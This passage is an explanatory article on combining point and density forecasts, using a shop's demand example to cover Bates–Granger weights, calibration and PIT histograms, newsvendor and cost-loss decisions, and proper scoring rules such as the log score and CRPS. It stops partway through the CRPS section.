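# Combining density forecasts and combining point forecasts: how to represent uncertainty for decision-makers

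## Point forecasts, density forecasts and what it means to combine them

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one, such as next quarter's inflation, the wind speed at a power station in two hours, or the number of units a shop will sell next week. Someone who holds several forecasts rarely knows which will turn out best, and combining them avoids having to rely on one. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, catalogued more than 200 publications and found near-unanimous agreement that combining improves accuracy, often even with a simple average.

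Most of that literature is about averaging single numbers. But a forecaster can also state how likely each possible outcome is, and combining such forecasts means merging whole probability distributions.

A point forecast is a single-number prediction of an unknown quantity. A density forecast, also called a predictive distribution, is a full probability distribution for that quantity. Suppose a shop wants to know next week's demand for a product. Forecaster A's density forecast is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and Forecaster B's is normal with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. If the shop asks each for a point forecast, it gets 100 and 120. The individual forecasts that go into a combination are called component forecasts, and the simple average of these two is 110.

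Neither forecaster would have picked 110. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability that the outcome is at or below a given value, so it shows where 110 falls in each forecast. A's CDF at 110 is 0.84, so A puts the chance of demand above 110 at 16%. B's CDF at 110 is 0.02, so B puts that chance at 98%.

The same curve, read in the other direction, gives quantiles. The quantile for a given probability is the value that the outcome stays at or below with that probability. A's 0.9 quantile is 112.8 and B's is 126.4, so each forecaster expects demand to exceed their own figure one time in ten. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, which is 83.6 to 116.4 for A and 111.8 to 128.2 for B. The two intervals overlap by less than five units.

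### Why averaging two point forecasts helps

The standard theory comes from *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), by John Bates and Clive Granger. They started from Barnard's 1963 finding that the simple average of two forecasts of airline passenger miles had a smaller error variance than either forecast alone, as Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. Bates and Granger asked which weighted average would do best.

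Write each forecast's error as the outcome minus the forecast. Assume that both forecasts are unbiased (their errors average zero), that the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and that the correlation between the errors is $\rho$. Put weight $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B. The error of the combined forecast is then the same weighted average of the two errors, with variance

$$w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_B^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

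This is a parabola in $w$, and setting its slope to zero gives the variance-minimising weight on A:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and each forecast gets a weight inversely proportional to its error variance. For the shop, suppose the stated standard deviations of 10 and 5 are also the true standard deviations of the errors. A's error variance is then 100 and B's is 25, so A gets a weight of 0.2 and B gets 0.8. The combined forecast is 116, with an error variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. Equal weights give 110 with a standard deviation of about 5.6, which is worse than using B alone.

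Adding forecast A improves on B, even though A is twice as inaccurate, because their errors don't always point the same way. When A is too low and B too high, the errors partly cancel in the average, and independent errors fall on opposite sides half the time. If both forecasts had error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors had correlation $\rho$, the best combination would have error variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. That is half the original variance when the errors are independent, and no improvement when they are perfectly correlated ($\rho = 1$).

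With unequal accuracy the correlation has a stranger effect. These are the results for A and B:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on A | Best weight on B | Standard deviation, best weights | Standard deviation, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

A's best weight is zero at a correlation of 0.5 and negative above that. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the general condition: both weights lie between zero and one only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 5/10 here. At a correlation of 0.8, A's weight is negative because A tends to miss in the same direction as B but by more. If A's forecast is 20 below B's, B's is probably too low as well, and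 the best combined forecast is about 127, above both.

Nobody knows these variances and correlations exactly, so people estimate them from past errors. Claeskens and colleagues show that the theoretical guarantee then no longer holds, because the randomness of the estimated weights usually adds to the variance of the combination. The combination can then be worse than the simple average or even than one of its components.

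Combining helps in a different way in one of Bates and Granger's own examples, where they forecast a yearly output index for the gas, electricity and water sector with a linear trend and an exponential trend. In the recalculation that Clements reports, the squared errors for 1950 to 1965 sum to 263.3 for the linear trend and 84.4 for the exponential one. A combination with weight 0.16 on the linear trend reduces the sum to 78.8. This gain is modest and benefits from hindsight, since the weight depends on errors from all sixteen years. The theorem assumes unbiased forecasts, but here the exponential trend tended to overshoot and the linear trend to undershoot, and the gain comes largely from these biases offsetting each other. Correcting the exponential forecasts each year for their average past error, without combining, reduces the sum to 77.0.

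Errors can also differ because forecasters have different information, and averaging their forecasts then uses that information inefficiently. Granger pointed this out in 1989, and Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, calculates the loss. Suppose ten forecasters all see the same public signal about the outcome, each also sees a private signal, and every signal has an independent error with variance 1. Each forecaster sensibly averages their two signals, which gives an error variance of 0.5. The average of the ten forecasts has an error variance of 0.275, whereas someone who could see all eleven signals would reach 0.09. The average does worse because the public signal has half the weight in every forecast, so its error doesn't cancel. Wallis finds a similar inefficiency in combining density forecasts.

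### From a combined number to a combined distribution

Bates and Granger's calculation needs the variances of both forecasts' errors and the correlation between those errors, but it uses this information about uncertainty only to choose the weights. The planner receives only the combined forecast, 116. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Forecast combinations* that the vast majority of combination studies have dealt with point forecasts, even though a point forecast without a measure of uncertainty tells a decision-maker too little.

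The shop's analyst could report the standard deviation of 4.5 along with the 116, but the 4.5 doesn't depend on how far apart this week's forecasts are. The formula would still give 4.5 if B had forecast 101 instead of 120. If both forecasters are unbiased and their errors are independent and as large as they state, the gap between their forecasts has a standard deviation of about 11, and a gap of 20 or more should occur in only about one week in fourteen. A planner who sees one might reasonably suspect that at least one forecaster is biased or overconfident, which the theory rules out by assumption.

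The planner also cannot infer the uncertainty from the forecasters' disagreement alone. Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics*, stress that disagreement is only one component of forecast uncertainty. For example, two forecasters who both report a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 agree with each other, but both are still quite unsure of the outcome.

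Combining the distributions themselves is an older idea than Bates and Granger's article. In 1961 the statistician Mervyn Stone considered a group that agrees on its aims but not on the probabilities, and suggested that it act on a weighted average of its members' distributions. He called this rule the Opinion Pool, and it is now usually called the linear pool. In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Robert Winkler considered a decision-maker who consults several experts. A survey of American economic forecasters that began the same year asked for probabilities as well as point forecasts, and Wallis notes that Zarnowitz published averages of its distributions as early as 1969. Research still concentrated on point forecasts for decades. According to Aastveit and colleagues, the survey's published densities weighted all respondents equally, and for a long time economists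 paid little attention to whether other weights would be better. Interest grew as institutions began to publish distributions, among them the Bank of England, whose quarterly "fan charts" for inflation have shown bands of probability since 1996. Meanwhile, weather centres were running their models many times from slightly different starting points and treating the results as a sample of possible weather. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery called the quest for good probabilistic forecasts a driving force in meteorology. In the same year, the economists Hall and Mitchell proposed a way of choosing weights for combined densities.

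### Calibration, sharpness and the probability integral transform

One can judge a point forecast by subtracting it from the outcome. A density forecast is harder to judge because it is a curve and the outcome is a single number. Gneiting and colleagues separate two properties of density forecasts. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Sharpness is how narrow the density forecast is, regardless of the outcome. The shop can already see that B's forecast is sharper than A's, but it needs many weeks of B's forecasts and the matching outcomes to find out whether B is calibrated.

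The usual check is the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast's CDF evaluated at the outcome. If demand turns out to be 110, the PIT is 0.84 for A and 0.02 for B. A single value is very weak evidence, since even a perfect forecaster gets a PIT of 0.02 or lower one time in fifty. But over many weeks a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram should be roughly flat. A tenth of outcomes should fall below the forecaster's 0.1 quantile, another tenth between the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles, and so on.

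When the histogram isn't flat, its shape can indicate what is wrong with the forecast. If B keeps stating a standard deviation of 5 while B's errors have a standard deviation of 10, demand exceeds B's 0.9 quantile about 26% of the time instead of 10%, and falls below B's 0.1 quantile just as often. The outcomes pile up in the end bins, and the histogram is U-shaped, which indicates an underdispersed (too narrow) forecast. If A states a standard deviation of 10 when the errors have a standard deviation of 5, only about half a percent of outcomes land in the top bin and most land near the centre. The histogram then has a hump, which indicates an overdispersed (too wide) forecast. A histogram that slopes steadily to one side usually means the forecast is biased.

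Gneiting and colleagues applied these checks to three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border, with 5,136 forecasts from each. The 90% intervals from all three methods performed well, containing between 88.4% and 90.4% of the outcomes. But the 50% intervals from one method, a standard time-series model, contained 55.6%. Its distributions were somewhat too wide in the middle, which checking only the 90% intervals would have missed.

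A flat PIT histogram is not enough to identify the best forecaster, though. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, Gneiting and colleagues drew a number from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number, with standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster knows the number and reports the right distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and reports the same long-run distribution every time. Another forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, hands each forecast at random to one of three students, of whom one always aims too low, one aims too high, and one makes the distribution too wide. All three forecasters get an essentially flat PIT histogram, and their 90% intervals contain close to 90% of the outcomes. But the average width of those intervals is 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, 3.62 for Hamill's and 4.65 for the climatological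 one.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Anyone can narrow a distribution by choosing a smaller standard deviation, so narrowness counts in a forecast's favour only if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) restates the aim with the qualification that the forecaster works from the information available. The climatological forecaster is calibrated but falls short of this aim because it ignores some of that information.

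Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is equivalent to the ideal forecast, but they also constructed cases in which a forecaster satisfies the condition behind the flat histogram with distributions that are on average narrower than the ideal ones. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, objected that neither they nor their critics had defined calibration generally enough. Looking for the sharpest calibrated forecast is still a useful working rule for weeding out bad forecasts, but it doesn't help when one forecast is a little better calibrated and another a little sharper. To choose between such forecasts, people use a single score that reflects both properties, such as the log score or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

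## What a planning decision needs from a forecast

The shop has to order its stock before the week begins. Suppose each unit costs 1 and sells for 10, and any left over at the end of the week are worthless. Each unit the shop is short then loses it 9 in profit, and each unit left over loses it 1.

### How much to order

The shop can work out its order one unit at a time. If it has already decided on 100 units, a 101st will sell only if demand reaches 101, which has probability $p$. The extra unit earns 9 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise, so its expected profit is $9p - (1-p) = 10p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.1. The shop should keep adding units until the chance of selling the next one drops to 10%. At that point demand has a 90% chance of being at or below the order, so the best order is the 0.9 quantile of demand.

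For the general rule, write $c_u$ for the cost of one unit short and $c_o$ for the cost of one unit left over. Demand is $D$, with CDF $F$, and the order is $q$. The expected cost is

$$C(q) = c_u\,\mathbb{E}[\max(D-q,0)] + c_o\,\mathbb{E}[\max(q-D,0)].$$

The expected number of units left over is $\int_0^q F(y)\,dy$, because the unit at position $y$ stays on the shelf whenever demand falls short of it, which has probability $F(y)$. The expected shortage is $\mathbb{E}[D] - q$ plus the expected leftovers. Substituting both gives the form that *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) uses:

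$$C(q) = c_u(\mathbb{E}[D] - q) + (c_u + c_o)\int_0^q F(y)\,dy.$$

The slope of this curve is $-c_u + (c_u+c_o)F(q)$. It rises with $q$, so the cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

$$F(q^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, and the best order is the quantile of demand at that ratio. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who decides each morning how many copies to stock. The rule changes slightly when demand comes in whole units. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026) prove in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* that an order is then optimal if the probability of demand below it is at most the critical ratio and the probability of demand at or below it is at least that ratio.

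With costs of 9 and 1, the critical ratio is 0.9, so the shop should order the 0.9 quantile of the forecast it uses, which is about 113 units for A and 126 for B. Both orders are above the forecaster's mean because each unit short costs nine times as much as each unit left over. Ordering A's mean of 100 would raise the expected cost under A's forecast from 17.6 to 39.9, and ordering B's mean of 120 would raise it under B's forecast from 8.8 to 19.9.

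The mean of a symmetric forecast is also its 0.5 quantile, so ordering the mean is right only when the two costs are equal, which makes the critical ratio 0.5. If the costs were reversed, to 1 for a unit short and 9 for a unit left over, the best orders would be about 87 for A and 114 for B, both below the means. For a skewed forecast, the mean can be wrong even with equal costs. An exponential distribution with mean 100 has a median of 69. Its mean is the 0.63 quantile, which would be the right order only if a shortage cost about 1.7 times as much as a leftover.

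The mean and standard deviation are enough if the planner also knows that the distribution is normal, since they then determine every quantile. Otherwise they can mislead. Suppose a product sells 98 units in nineteen weeks out of twenty and 144 in the twentieth, when a large customer orders. Its mean is about 100 and its standard deviation about 10, as in A's forecast, but its 0.9 quantile is 98 rather than 113. Stocking enough for the large customer would waste money in too many other weeks.

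Cristi and colleagues construct pairs of demand distributions that share the mean, the variance and every higher moment, but have best order quantities that differ by any chosen factor. Any ordering rule that uses only the moments, even a randomized one, earns less than an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible profit under at least one of the two distributions. These distributions include extremely large demands with tiny probabilities, so no shop will face one. The result still proves that even a very detailed summary of a distribution can omit what the decision needs.

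A shop that knows its costs needs only one quantile of the demand distribution. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) uses this fact. The best order is a quantile of demand given what the shop knows that week, so the shop can estimate it directly by quantile regression, which fits a chosen quantile instead of the mean. The full distribution is useful because one forecast usually serves many decisions. Critical ratios differ between products and change when prices change, and a forecaster who doesn't know the user's costs can't know which quantile to report.

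Some ordering problems need more than a quantile even for a single decision. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) allows for a fixed penalty whenever stock runs out, however small the shortage. Its condition for the best stock reduces to the critical-ratio rule if there is no such penalty and the purchase price is constant. With the penalty, the condition also includes the demand density at the order quantity, which determines how much one more unit reduces the chance of running out. In a simulated example in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), a supplier orders three periods ahead and can later add units at a higher price or cancel some for a fee. The supplier pays for each change of plan, so how much the forecast distribution moves between updates also matters.

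### Whether to take precautions

Many planning decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. A city evacuates before a possible hurricane or it doesn't. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, $L$ the loss that acting would avoid if the bad event happens, and $U$ any loss that happens with the event either way. If the event has probability $p$, the expected cost of acting is $C + pU$ and the expected cost of doing nothing is $p(L+U)$. The unavoidable loss cancels, and acting is cheaper when

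$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose the shop can book a second delivery van for 60, which would avoid a loss of 300 if demand exceeds 110. Booking is worthwhile if the probability of demand exceeding 110 is above 60/300, or 20%. That probability is 16% under forecast A and 98% under forecast B, so the shop should book the van if it believes B but not if it believes A. If the van cost 30, the threshold would be 10% and both forecasts would justify booking it. The average of the two point forecasts, 110, does not help with either decision.

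The newsvendor rule is this cost-loss rule applied to each unit in turn. Stocking the 101st unit costs 1 and avoids losing 10 in revenue if a 101st customer turns up. The threshold is again 1/10.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) used the rule to compare a single high-resolution forecast with an ensemble of many model runs, both from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours in Europe in the summer of 2014, forecast four and six days ahead. A user of the single forecast takes precautions whenever it contains the event. A user of the ensemble takes precautions when the share of runs containing the event exceeds the user's own $C/L$. Palmer and Richardson rated each strategy on a scale from 0, the value of knowing only how often such rain falls, to 1, the value of a perfect forecast.

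The ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast at every cost-loss ratio. Users with high or low ratios got no value from the single forecast and would have done better relying on the long-run frequency of rain. A yes-or-no forecast gives every user the same instruction, but someone whose precautions cost 2% of the possible loss is safer taking them every day, because one missed rainstorm cancels the savings from dozens of correct dry forecasts. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a yes-or-no forecast is most valuable to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the event's long-run frequency. Palmer and Richardson add that attaching a distribution of past errors to the single forecast makes it more valuable, though the ensemble was still more valuable in the medium range.

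The threshold $C/L$ is right only if the probabilities are calibrated. If events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen 25% of the time, a user with a ratio of 0.2 will not act, even though acting would lower their expected cost.

### When a point forecast is enough

The simplest case is a choice between options whose costs are linear in the outcome. Suppose a courier offers to deliver the shop's orders for 5 per unit or for a flat 575 a week. The per-unit offer has an expected cost of five times mean demand, or 500 under A's forecast and 600 under B's. The shop should accept the per-unit price if it trusts A and the flat price if it trusts B. The standard deviations of the forecasts don't affect the choice.

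The mean is also enough when the cost of an error grows with its square. If the planner chooses $x$ and the outcome is $Y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2.$$

The planner can't change the variance, so the best choice is the mean. This extends to problems with linear effects and quadratic costs. Suppose a reservoir has level $s$, expects an uncertain inflow $Y$ with mean $\mu$, and has a target level $T$. The operator releases an amount $x$. Let the cost be $(s+Y-x-T)^2 + r x^2$, where the second term is the cost of releasing water. The expected cost is

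$$(s+\mu-x-T)^2 + r x^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

which is lowest at $x = (s+\mu-T)/(1+r)$. The operator releases exactly as much as if the inflow were certain to equal its mean. Economists call this property certainty equivalence. The variance of the inflow makes the operator worse off on average, but it gives no reason to act differently.

Certainty equivalence fails when the cost is not quadratic. If a level above the dam's crest floods a town while a low level loses only a little electricity, the operator needs the probability of a large inflow. Certainty equivalence also fails when the effect of the action is uncertain. If releasing $x$ lowers the level by $kx$, where $k$ has mean 1 and variance $v$ and is independent of the inflow, the best release becomes $(s+\mu-T)/(1+r+v)$. The operator should then release less than if $k$ were known to be 1, because a larger release makes the level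 more uncertain.

### Which point forecast?

Even when a single number is enough, the forecaster has to know which one. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and then grade it with some error measure. The mean of the forecaster's distribution minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and the $\alpha$ quantile minimises the expected value of a loss that equals $\alpha$ per unit when the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ per unit when it is too high. With $\alpha = 0.9$, this last loss is the shop's cost divided by ten.

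Gneiting illustrates the problem with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset's value. Each day's value is the square of a normal variable with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows each day's variance and forecasts the value's true mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average errors under four common measures. Percentage error divides the error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. The last row is for a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows and is told the measure in advance.

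| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Told the measure in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, has lower absolute and percentage errors than the statistician, and the optimist has the lowest relative error. The statistician had the right distribution every day, but the mean was the right summary of it only for squared error. If the day's variance is $\sigma^2$, the best forecast is $\sigma^2$ for squared error, $0.455\sigma^2$ for absolute error, $2.366\sigma^2$ for relative error, and as close to zero as possible for percentage error.

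In three surveys of business forecasting that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error. A firm that chooses its demand forecaster by this measure tends to reward low forecasts, which is a problem for a shop that loses nine times as much from a shortage as from a leftover.

Forecasting software has the same ambiguity. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) explain in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* that a model trained to minimise absolute error predicts the median, while one trained on the quantile loss predicts the chosen quantile. Two programs can therefore learn the same distribution from the same data and print different "forecasts". The ambiguity also affects combined forecasts. If A takes the request to mean a safe order and replies 113, while B replies with a mean of 120, their average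 of 116.5 estimates neither the mean nor the 0.9 quantile.

Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the error measure in advance or asking for a named feature of their distribution, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Asking for a feature doesn't always work. Planners who worry about extremes may want the average outcome in the worst tenth of cases, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proves that no error measure for that number alone makes the true value the best one to report, so planners have no sound way to rank forecasters who supply only that number.

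### Two reopening policies with similar medians

In the spring of 2020, many US counties had to decide when to let non-essential workplaces reopen after the first wave of COVID-19. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 research groups with 17 models to project the effects of four policies in a generic county of about 100,000 people, with 180 reported cases and 6 deaths by 15 May. The policies were to keep workplaces closed for six months, reopen when cases fell to 5% of their peak, reopen two weeks after the peak, or reopen at once. For each policy, the groups projected infections, deaths, the peak number of people in hospital, the chance of a new outbreak and the days of closure.

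Each group supplied 100 quantiles for every combination of policy and outcome, enough to describe a whole distribution including its tails. Shea and colleagues averaged the groups' CDFs with equal weights in two rounds. Between rounds, the groups saw one another's anonymized results and discussed them, which exposed some misunderstandings. For example, groups had counted the days of closure from different starting dates, so part of the first round's disagreement came from the counting rather than from different views of the epidemic.

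In the final results, the median peak in hospital admissions was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. In a county with 200 hospital beds, however, the chance that the peak would exceed capacity was 11% if workplaces stayed closed and 34% if they reopened. An administrator who saw only the medians would have had little reason to prepare differently for the two policies. Suppose setting up an overflow ward costs a fifth as much as the harm it would prevent. By the cost-loss rule, the county should set one up if workplaces reopen after two weeks but not if they stay closed.

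The medians were not similar for every outcome. Staying closed reduced median infections by 82% compared with reopening at once, and the two-week rule reduced them by 46%, so a planner interested only in infections could have seen a difference without any distributions. Staying closed also meant 184 days of closure, against a median of 96. Shea and colleagues did not weigh the closures against the health benefits, and the probabilities alone can't settle which policy was better.

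The accuracy of the 11% and 34% is also hard to judge. Shea and colleagues compared the projected deaths under continued closure with reported deaths in 84 real counties of similar size that had kept such restrictions. The real counties had a median of 48 deaths, and the middle half had between 27 and 71. The projection had a median of 73, and its middle half ran from 12 to 228. They expected the projection to be wider, since the real counties followed only some of the paths the epidemic could have taken. But the comparison covers deaths, so it does not test the hospital probabilities. Single models would probably have been a worse guide to the risk, because they typically expressed less than half of the uncertainty in the combined distribution.

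### Planning with a safety margin

Planners can also account for uncertainty without a density forecast by adding a margin to a point forecast. This is sensible, and with the right margin it gives the same order as the newsvendor rule. An order of 113, for example, is A's point forecast of 100 plus a margin of 13. But choosing that margin amounts to assuming a distribution and a critical ratio, even if the planner hasn't thought about either.

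Suppose the shop's policy is to order 10% more than the forecast. For A, that is 110, the 0.84 quantile, which is the best order if a shortage costs about 5 times as much as a leftover. For B, it is 132, the 0.992 quantile, which is the best order if a shortage costs about 120 times as much. The shop's costs are the same in both cases, so the policy is inconsistent. It adds the same 10% even though B's forecast is twice as precise as A's.

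Some inventory writers before 1951 fixed the acceptable probability of a stock-out in advance, so that a wider forecast distribution led to a larger safety margin. Arrow and colleagues replied that the choice of this probability still depends on "some implicit evaluations of the damage" from unmet demand, and that it was better to make those evaluations explicit. They conceded that outside commercial firms this damage can be estimated only roughly.

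A planner can do reasonably well with a guess at the costs, but a margin based on the wrong standard deviation can be off by a lot. Under A's forecast, doubling the cost of a shortage from 9 to 18 raises the best order only from 113 to 116. If the cost stayed at 9 but the standard deviation of demand were 20 instead of A's 10, the best order would rise to 126.

Margins work best when uncertainty is stable and the planner has good records of past errors, which can also be used to build an explicit distribution. Sales records can be a poor substitute for demand records, as in the setting of *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026). When a shop runs out, its sales equal its stock, and it never learns how much more it could have sold. A shop that stocks 113 units a week will never record sales of 120, so a margin based on its sales will tend to be too small in the part of the distribution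 that determines the order.

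## How a density forecast is scored

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a density forecast and the outcome into a number. With a year of forecasts from A and B, the shop could average each forecaster's scores to see who did better, or pay them by score. The shop has to choose the formula carefully, because some that look natural give forecasters a reason to report something they don't believe.

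### Proper scoring rules

In the simplest case, the forecast is a probability for a yes-or-no event. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and their penalty is the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of rain.

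In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap. He wanted a score that forecasters couldn't "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, and the other term is smallest when $p = q$. Honesty is therefore the best policy.

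The same idea applies to whole distributions. Let $Q$ be the distribution that the forecaster believes, $P$ the one they report, and $S(P,y)$ the score when the outcome is $y$, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[S(Q,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[S(P,Y)]$$

for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. For scores where lower is better, the inequality goes the other way.

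The linear score of a density forecast is the density it gave to the outcome. It rewards putting a lot of probability near what happened, but it is improper because a forecaster can expect a higher score by reporting a distribution they don't believe. Suppose B believes that demand is normal with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Reporting that distribution gives an expected linear score of 0.056, while reporting a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.078, which is 39% better. Narrowing the forecast further raises the expected score a little more. The expected score is an average of the reported density, weighted by what B believes, so B does best by putting all the probability on the value B thinks most likely.

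Propriety matters even when forecasters are honest, because people also use scores to choose between models. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) tested this in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* on 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made with five runs of a weather model. Each density forecast was a normal distribution centered on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation equal to their spread times an inflation factor. The typical error was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread only 2.13, so a sensible factor should be near 1.55.

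They then looked for the factor with the best average score. It was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, both of which are proper. Under the linear score, which is improper, it was 0.05, which would cut an already too small spread to a twentieth of its size. It was 0.02 under another improper score, the probability that the forecast gave to values within one millibar of the outcome. Tuning the system with either improper score would have produced nearly certain forecasts that were wrong almost every time.

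Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the long-run distribution, by the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such ratios are generally improper. For the Brier score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

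### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, $\log f(y)$. Higher is better. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

$$\log f(y) = -\log\sigma - \tfrac12\log(2\pi) - \tfrac12\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

If demand is 125, one standard deviation above B's mean, B's log score is about −3.0. The score falls to −10.5 if demand is 140 and to −34.5 if demand is 160.

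Taking the logarithm is enough to make the linear score proper. If the forecaster believes density $q$ and reports density $p$, the expected loss from misreporting is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(Y)] = \int q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy.$$

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$. To see that it can't be negative, use the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Then

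$$-\int q\log\frac{q}{p} = \int q\log\frac{p}{q} \le \int q\left(\frac{p}{q}-1\right) \le 0,$$

because both densities integrate to 1. The divergence is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution, so the log score is strictly proper.

The same argument works if $q$ is the true distribution of demand. Over many weeks, the forecast with the best average log score is the one with the smallest divergence from $q$, so Hall and Mitchell proposed choosing the weights of a combination to maximise its average log score. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the densities they gave to the whole record of outcomes. I. J. Good called this quantity the weight of evidence in the 1950s.

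The log score is the logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it drops quickly as that density approaches zero. B's density is about 1,800 times smaller at 140 than at 125, and nearly 50 trillion times smaller at 160 than at 125. If an outcome with zero forecast density occurs, the forecast scores minus infinity for that week, and its average score stays at minus infinity however well it does in other weeks.

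The log score depends only on the density the forecast gives to the actual outcome, a property known as locality. Suppose two forecasters give the same density to 125, but one puts most of the remaining probability near 130 and the other near 300. If demand is 125, they get the same log score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) defends locality on the grounds that it might seem unreasonable for a score to depend on anything except the value given to the actual outcome. It also notes that every smooth, proper and local score for a continuous quantity is a rescaled log score, possibly with a constant added. Gneiting and Raftery consider the case for locality open to debate, and report that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for near misses.

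The log score also needs a density, which some forecasts lack. A rainfall forecast usually has a lump of probability at exactly zero, and a set of simulated values has no density until someone smooths it. When demand comes in whole numbers, a forecaster can raise the score without learning anything new about demand. If the forecaster starts with a smooth density and squeezes the probability around each whole number into a spike 0.01 units wide, the density at every whole number becomes 100 times higher, which adds 4.6 to the log score each week. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem came up in a forecasting competition in 2005. The shop can avoid it simply by scoring the probability of each whole number instead of the density.

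### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS avoids densities by using the forecast's CDF, $F$. Once the outcome $y$ is known, the ideal CDF would have been a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast's CDF and that step:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

Lower is better. If the forecast is a single number $m$, its CDF is also a step. The gap is 1 between $m$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS equals the absolute error $|m-y|$. It is in the same units as demand, and the shop can use it to compare a density forecast directly with a point forecast. For a normal forecast, with $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$,

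$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

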